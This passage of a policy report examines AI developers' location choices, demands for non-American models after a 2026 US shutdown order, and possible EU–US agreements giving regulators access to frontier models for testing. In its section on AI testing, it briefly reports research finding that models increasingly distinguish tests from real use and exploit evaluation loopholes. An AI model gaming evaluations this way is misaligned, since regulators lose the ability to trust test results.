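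TikTok moved its data and Manus moved its headquarters and staff, but in both cases a government still objected to who owned or would own the technology. The TikTok settlement would be hard to copy for a frontier model. The joint venture can retrain a recommendation system on American data, but a separate American company running a Chinese frontier model would need all the weights. China might refuse to let the weights be exported. It has controlled exports of recommendation algorithms since 2020 and could do the same for weights.

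American developers also look at ownership when they choose customers. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in China or other countries it does not support, wherever those customers operate, though the law did not require this. OpenAI's 2024 block on API access from China depended mainly on where a request came from, so a Chinese company's Singapore office could get past it more easily. A Chinese-owned start-up that depends on American models may therefore have a commercial reason to change its ownership as well as its location.

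### Demand for models from outside America

After the June shutdown, politicians in several countries called for AI that Washington could not withdraw. Four days after the order, Nolan (2026) collected many of these reactions, mostly speeches and proposals, in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*. Mistral was reportedly in talks to raise $3.5 billion, but even a completed investment would not show that any customer had left an American model.

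The largest sum was in a package that the European Commission proposed on 3 June, before the shutdown. It aimed for €422 billion of investment over ten years in chips, data centres, cloud computing, AI and open-source software, but the Commission did not confirm how it would be financed. Nolan reports that only about 10% of cloud contracts under the proposal would carry a strong requirement for European sovereignty. Some public bodies had also switched products before the June order. The European Parliament had replaced Google's search engine with the French service Qwant, and Germany, France and the Netherlands had moved some public-sector systems off Microsoft. None of these changes involved replacing a frontier model.

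There appear to be no published figures on how many customers changed models because of the shutdown. Signed contracts or a lasting fall in foreign use of American models would be better evidence of switching than a minister's speech. A hospital might also keep its American model and add a European one as a fallback, which would protect it from another shutdown without the American developer losing a customer. The European model would probably still run on American-designed chips, but the US could not turn off chips already in a French data centre by writing to a developer in San Francisco.

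### Power, chips and other reasons to choose a site

Complying with the law is one of several costs that a developer weighs when choosing a country. Suppose a developer plans a 100-megawatt data centre, and electricity costs five cents more per kilowatt-hour in one country than in another. Running at full power all year, the data centre would cost an extra 100,000 kW × 8,760 hours × $0.05, or about $44 million, in the more expensive country. If its chips and servers cost $3 billion and stay useful for five years, each month that they sit idle wastes $50 million. A month's wait for an export licence or a grid connection would therefore cost more than a year of the extra electricity charges. A developer may reasonably prefer a country with strict but settled rules to one with light rules and uncertain access to chips.

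Funding often comes with conditions on where a company operates. DIGITIMES reports that venture funding in China reached $16.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026, but went increasingly to companies committed to developing at home. Singapore has announced the equivalent of $789 million for growing start-ups, with a focus on AI. That could help a young company but would not pay for many frontier training runs.

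Staff are harder to move than money. A developer can open a London office for engineers who cannot get American visas, but doing so also brings their knowledge within reach of British courts. Tax seems less important than these concerns, at least for a developer without profits. An American company cannot easily leave the US tax system by creating a foreign parent company, because the US can still tax the parent as American if the American company's former shareholders own at least 80% of it and the group does little business in the parent's country.

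### Do strict rules drive developers away?

The argument that strict laws drive AI developers abroad starts from their freedom to put the next laboratory or data centre almost anywhere. Legal costs weigh most on small companies, and founders may leave before their companies appear in any count of local developers. Europe has strict AI rules and no developer that matches the leading American ones. Meta has also withheld products from Europe and blamed regulation, though this affects only where it offers those products.

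Europe's weakness also has other causes. It had fallen behind before the AI Act became law in 2024, and Nolan lists high energy costs and a shortage of capital alongside regulation. The United States and China have very different rules, yet together they control about 90% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI figures that Nolan cites. A developer that moved out of Europe would still be subject to the AI Act unless it also gave up its European customers. Anthropic announced offices in Paris and Munich in November 2025, three months after the Act's duties for general-purpose models began, which suggests that it considered the European market worth the work of complying.

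OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all kept their headquarters in California after SB 53 took effect in January 2026. But the law requires less than many critics of AI regulation feared, and a company could not escape it just by moving its head office to Nevada. Bengio and colleagues found in February that most AI risk management was still voluntary, so developers have had few strict safety laws to avoid.

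Better evidence that strict rules drive developers away would be a laboratory that left after a new law passed, while similar laboratories not covered by the law stayed. The law would have to depend on where the laboratory is located, because otherwise it would still apply after the move. Site-selection records could show whether the laboratory moved because of the law or the price of electricity, and figures on where founders register new companies could show whether the jurisdiction was also losing companies that never started there. The opposite view would be better supported if developers kept building in strict jurisdictions after regulators began enforcing the rules, even though equally good power and chips were available elsewhere.

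So far, rules about chips and ownership have moved more activity than safety rules have. That is unsurprising, because safety duties add costs, while a chip ban can stop a training run altogether. There is perhaps a one in fifty chance that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta will move its headquarters out of the United States by the end of 2027. There seems to be closer to a one in three chance that at least one of them will delay or withhold a major model in the EU and publicly blame the AI Act. Chinese developers will almost certainly still be using some advanced American chips outside China by then, whether under licence, below the export-control threshold or illegally.

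## Building agreements between governments

A developer can seldom escape a legal conflict by moving, but the two governments can remove it by agreement, as the CLOUD Act allows for some police requests. The best kind of agreement depends on what causes the conflict. If only an export licence requirement prevents a European tester from accessing an American model, a short change to US export rules would help more than a treaty on AI safety.

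### Seven remedies and what each needs

| Remedy | Conflict it can remove | Legal act, and who must consent | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export licence exception for foreign regulators | A regulator demands access that export law forbids | A rule from the US Commerce Department, without a vote in Congress | A later order overrides it, or it leaves out some testers' nationalities |
| Confidentiality agreement for test results | One state's secrecy rules block a disclosure that another requires | An arrangement between regulators, and legal authority for each to share trade secrets | Someone leaks the results, or a court orders their release |
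| Joint testing | Two regulators want separate access and only one can get it | A memorandum between the testing bodies, plus the developer's consent or a formal EU demand | Foreign testers may still need a licence |
| Mutual recognition of evaluations | A regulator must assess a model that it is not allowed to test | In the EU, an agreement that the Council approves, probably with Parliament's consent; in the US, an executive agreement and perhaps a statute | One inspector misses a danger and both rely on the result |
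| One incident report shared among authorities | Several laws require different reports on the same event | A common form, and changes to laws that name their own recipient | Companies write less because more agencies will read it |
| Duty to consult before a conflicting order | One government acts without weighing the other's demand | An agreement between the executives, with the Council's approval in the EU | A government claims an emergency, or consults and goes ahead anyway |
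| Treaty body | Two states both claim the final say over a model | A treaty that each state ratifies, which in the US normally takes two-thirds of the Senate | The United States or China stays out |

A licence exception would be the quickest remedy because the Commerce Department can write one alone. US export law already has an exception for cooperating governments, but it covers national governments, not the European Commission. Most exceptions also do not apply to the military-intelligence rule that Lutnick cited in June. A new exception would have to name the AI Office and ENISA, and state that it still applies after a developer receives an "is informed" letter.

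The EU already has most of the law it needs for a confidentiality agreement. Article 78 of the AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have promised adequate protection. American officials have less freedom because federal law makes it a crime for them to disclose trade secrets without legal authority. In 2012 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration that authority for drug inspections. Officials would probably need similar authority from Congress to share trade secrets from AI tests, unless the developer consented.

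The Commission cannot sign an international agreement alone. In 1991 it signed an antitrust agreement with the United States, under which each side would notify the other of cases that affected the other's interests. France sued, and in 1994 the Court of Justice held that the Commission had no power to conclude the agreement. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, had to approve it the following year. In 2016 the court held that some non-binding agreements also need the Council's approval.

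The antitrust agreement also shows that a duty to consult does not guarantee that governments will reach the same decision. American and European officials worked together on General Electric's purchase of Honeywell, but in 2001 the EU still blocked the deal after the United States had approved it. Consultation would at least have given allies some warning in June 2026. Aerdts (2026), a Dutch state secretary, confirmed in a written answer that European users had lost access through an American decision, with no European say or right of appeal.

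California would have to amend SB 53 before developers could file a single incident report for both the state and the EU. The law allows state officials to accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule, but not a report filed with the EU.

### Drug factories and 21 years of negotiation

Drug regulators inspect factories to check that every batch of a medicine matches its label. For years American and European inspectors visited many of the same factories and applied similar standards, known as good manufacturing practice. In 1998 the two sides agreed to recognise each other's inspections, provided that the FDA first judged the EU's national inspectorates equivalent to its own. A three-year transition period ended before the FDA had finished those assessments, and the arrangement never came into use.

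They tried again in 2014. FDA staff watched European auditors examine the national inspectorates and reviewed matters such as training and conflicts of interest. The 2012 law had made their task easier because a foreign inspectorate now only had to be capable of meeting American requirements, without working the same way as the FDA. The new terms took effect in November 2017. The FDA recognised eight countries' inspectorates at first and the 28th in July 2019, 21 years after the original agreement.

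Each regulator can now rely on the other's reports about factories in the other's territory, and may choose to do so for factories elsewhere. Either can still inspect a factory itself. European importers no longer have to retest each batch of a covered medicine that a US factory has made and tested. The agreement at first excluded vaccines and plasma-derived medicines.

The main benefit is that inspectors can spend more time in countries such as India and China. When the pandemic stopped most of the FDA's foreign travel in 2020, the agency could also use European reports instead of some visits. The regulators signed a separate confidentiality commitment in August 2017 so the FDA could send complete inspection reports, including trade secrets.

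### Aircraft and the cost of relying on another inspector

An aircraft maker first gets its design certified by the authority in its own country. Under an agreement in force since May 2011, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, accept much of each other's technical work when issuing their own certificates. The importing authority can concentrate on new or unusual features, and accepts some minor approvals without review. A joint board handles disagreements, and each side can still act alone to address a danger.

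Under this arrangement, EASA relied heavily on the FAA when it approved the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017, and the FAA had let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work. A flight-control system that neither authority had properly understood contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

EASA grounded the aircraft on 12 March 2019, a day before the FAA did. It then did its own review, including test flights, and allowed the aircraft back into service about ten weeks after the FAA. The agreement remained in force, though EASA has since looked more closely at American designs.

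An AI agreement would need to give each government the same right to act alone. AI developers also do much of the testing on their own models, so a regulator that accepted a foreign government's evaluation might be relying on the company's own tests.

### What AI testing still lacks

Drug and aircraft inspectors already had similar written standards, but AI testers do not yet agree on how to measure the same ability. Suppose a model breaks into a test server on 5% of its attempts. A laboratory that allows one attempt will report a success rate of 5%. A laboratory that allows 20 independent attempts and counts any success will report 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. A regulator with a 50% limit would approve the model based on the first figure but reject it based on the second.

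The international network of AI safety institutes met this problem in its first joint exercise in 2024, when American, British and Singaporean experts tested a Llama model and found that small differences in method could change the results. Models have also become harder to test. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Testing a model may therefore be less reliable than inspecting factory equipment, which works the same way whether or not an inspector is watching.

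*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons from other industries' attempts to align their rules, one of which is to agree on definitions and measurements early. One of its cases is nanotechnology, where the European Commission recommended a definition of nanomaterials in 2011, before laboratories could reliably measure many of them. The AI Act similarly regulates models with "high-impact capabilities" without an agreed test for them, and falls back on training compute.

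The two sides also lack trust in each other's inspectors. The FDA spent years observing European inspectorates, whereas CAISI and the AI Office have hardly had time to learn each other's methods. CAISI is also part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI exports and issued the June order, so a European official might reasonably wonder whether CAISI would report a dangerous flaw in a leading American product. An American official might have similar doubts about the AI Office, which has to promote European AI as well as supervise its rivals.

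CAISI concentrates on national security, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, while the AI Office must also consider threats to fundamental rights, so an American test could replace only part of a European one. Test results may also go out of date sooner than the inspections regulators share in other industries. A regulator may be able to rely on a clean inspection of a drug factory for a year or two, but an AI developer can release a new model or attach new tools within months.

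Mutual recognition of whole evaluations seems premature. Joint testing is more promising because each regulator can see how the other works before relying on its results. In late 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, so joint testing is practical, at least when no order forbids it.

### The institutes, the G7 and the September call

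The network of institutes began in November 2024 with ten members, including the United States, the EU, Britain, Japan and Kenya, but not China. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Later joint exercises covered AI agents and more languages. The network can help produce the agreed tests that mutual recognition needs, but it cannot give any member a right to see a model.

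The G7 countries have worked mainly on reporting. Their Hiroshima process, which Japan started in 2023, produced a voluntary code of conduct with 11 actions for developers. In 2025 about 20 organisations answered a common questionnaire, managed by the OECD, on how they followed the code. Regulators can compare the answers, but no regulator has to accept them in place of the documents it requires.

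The September call, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), goes further. It asks companies for safety protocols with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and sufficient access for independent evaluators. It asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

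Twenty countries and the European Commission initially signed the call, and Stanciuc counted 21 countries a day later. None of these countries hosts a leading frontier developer, and the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. The call directs its demand for testing at companies, so it leaves open who would make the tests compulsory.

Britain, France and Japan signed a declaration in Paris on 9 November, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states and nine companies. The signatories promise to build a common framework for evaluating models, publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and align how they classify incidents. They also accept safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", wording that could eventually support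 mutual recognition.

The declaration does not cover cases in which one government forbids what another demands. It also sets no shared limits on risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). The French safety group CeSIA complained that it is too weak. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

More proposals may follow. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen called in September for international collaboration on testing, according to The News International's *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks* (2026). The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global AI agreement while Britain holds the G20 presidency, Stanciuc reported.

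Some developers want common rules too. At the UN Security Council on 23 September, OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for common standards for measuring what frontier models can do and for faster systems for reporting incidents. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026)).

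### American objections and China's alternative

The US government objects to global governance of AI in principle. In February the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) described rejecting global governance as a way to pursue "real AI sovereignty". President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States totally rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and that he would not stifle AI's growth, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

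These objections apply most clearly to a treaty body and leave more room for a limited deal with allies. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reported in June that Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, saw potential benefits in working with other countries on some issues, and that talks with allies about certain national-security threats were continuing. The Center on International Cooperation also mentions a narrow US–China deal on AI incidents, so the US government will evidently cooperate even with a rival when the subject is limited enough.

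But the United States has a good argument against even a small agreement with the EU. The Commission could use its tests to restrict American products, and a standing right of access would leave Washington with less bargaining power. In return, the EU could offer information about closed Chinese models on the European market. The AI Act lets the Commission demand access to them, and a confidentiality agreement might allow it to share with CAISI what it learns about their cyber abilities.

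China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said on 15 September that China supports the United Nations (UN) as the "main channel" for governing AI, and that no country or company could find effective solutions alone (Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026)). The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework.

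China has also backed a new body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. In July, 29 countries signed a treaty to create it, with headquarters in Shanghai (Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026). In October, Guo invited more countries to join and linked the body to helping them build their own AI capacity (People's Daily Online, *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation*, 2026). None of these statements offers foreign inspectors access to a Chinese developer's records, so they would not resolve a dispute like the one over audit papers.

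The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes coordinated evaluations whose results other countries could compare and review. It also finds that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed have fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing information about near misses. The study's writing group was mostly Chinese, but the study does not represent the Chinese government's position.

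### What coordination could cost

Governments may agree only on rules that the least willing of them will accept. If an agreement treats those rules as sufficient, a stricter country could lose protections it already has. The drug and aviation agreements avoid much of this problem because each side keeps its own law and the right to act alone.

Sharing also makes secrets more likely to leak. If each agency had an independent 2% chance of leaking a test result in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 4% with two agencies and 18% with ten. A description of a model's weaknesses could help an attacker even if the weights stayed secure. These risks are a good reason to start with two regulators and share only summaries more widely.

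Common rules can also spread a mistake to every country that adopts them. Nobody knows yet whether training compute, revenue or measured ability is the best way to decide which developers need supervision. California and the EU have chosen different thresholds, and regulators can learn by comparing them. Agreeing on how to run and report a test would be safer than setting one worldwide threshold for what counts as dangerous.

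An agreement between Washington and Brussels would also exclude countries that use frontier models but host no developer. Kenya or Brazil, for example, might have to accept the results of tests that their officials did not help design. At the UN, President Macron called for countries to "build the capacity to audit these models", as quoted in Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Publishing test methods and non-sensitive results would help these countries, as would giving their experts places on joint teams. Without such offers, they may find the Shanghai organisation more attractive.

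### An outline EU–US agreement on regulator access

A narrow agreement could leave out mutual recognition and concentrate on the conflict most likely to arise, in which the AI Office demands a test that US export law forbids. It might contain seven articles:

1. The agreement covers models that pose systemic risk under the AI Act, if the developer is based in one party's territory and offers the model in the other's. It covers safety supervision only and never requires a transfer of weights.
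2. The developer's home government grants a standing licence for supervised API access by up to 20 named testers. They must be EU or US citizens who have passed a security check.
3. A third party that both governments approve keeps the access log. Export officials can see who logged in and when, but neither they nor the developer can read the tests.
4. Regulators may use the results only to supervise safety. They may not give them to trade officials or competing companies, and must report any leak within 24 hours.
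5. A government that plans to interrupt access gives the other 72 hours' notice. In an emergency it may act immediately, but must explain itself within 48 hours.
6. During an interruption, the home government's testers run the other regulator's tests within ten working days and send it the scores. The regulator suspends its deadline for access for up to 60 days.
7. Each year both governments publish how many requests they granted, delayed and refused. Either can leave the agreement with 90 days' notice.

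The United States could join through an executive agreement and a Commerce Department rule. The EU would need the Council's approval and possibly Parliament's consent. Article 6 should not require a change to the AI Act, because the Commission can already extend a deadline for a good reason.

The emergency clause is the agreement's main weakness because a government could abuse it, but the United States would almost certainly refuse to sign without it. Article 3 could also fail if the two governments disagreed over who should keep the log. Even so, the arrangement would be far easier to negotiate than a treaty body. There is perhaps a one in fifteen chance that the EU and the United States will sign a binding agreement of this kind before the end of 2027, and a one in five chance that Washington will create some licence exception for allied regulators.

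### The Mythos dispute under the agreement

The table assumes that the agreement had been in force since January 2026.

| What happened | What the agreement would have changed |
|---|---|
| In April and May, Anthropic shared Mythos Preview with selected partners, but not with ENISA | Probably nothing. ENISA mainly wanted to find flaws in European software, which is not safety supervision, and the Commission could not yet demand a test |
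| After Anthropic offered access, it and ENISA still had to settle how ENISA would secure the model | The talks might have been shorter if they had borrowed the rules on testers and logs |
| On 12 June the US order took effect at once | Washington would have owed Brussels an explanation by 14 June. Any named testers who already had access could have kept it unless the order specifically interrupted theirs |
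| On 26 June approved American organisations regained Mythos 5 | European regulators with a standing licence would not have had to wait for a place on the list |
| The controls ended on 30 June, and the Commission confirmed ENISA's access on 10 September | Standard security terms could have saved time, but Anthropic would still have had to agree or face a formal demand after 2 August |

European customers would still have lost Fable 5, because the agreement protects only regulators. The licence would also have had little immediate use, since Mythos 5 was three days old on 12 June and no EU institution had access to it.

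ENISA got access to Mythos 5 up to 93 days after the model's release. The export controls were in force for 18 of those days. The agreement could have removed that obstacle, but most of the delay came after Washington lifted the controls, when no known US order blocked access. To shorten that part of the delay, the EU would have needed either a formal demand under the AI Act or a separate agreement with Anthropic on using the model for cyber defence.
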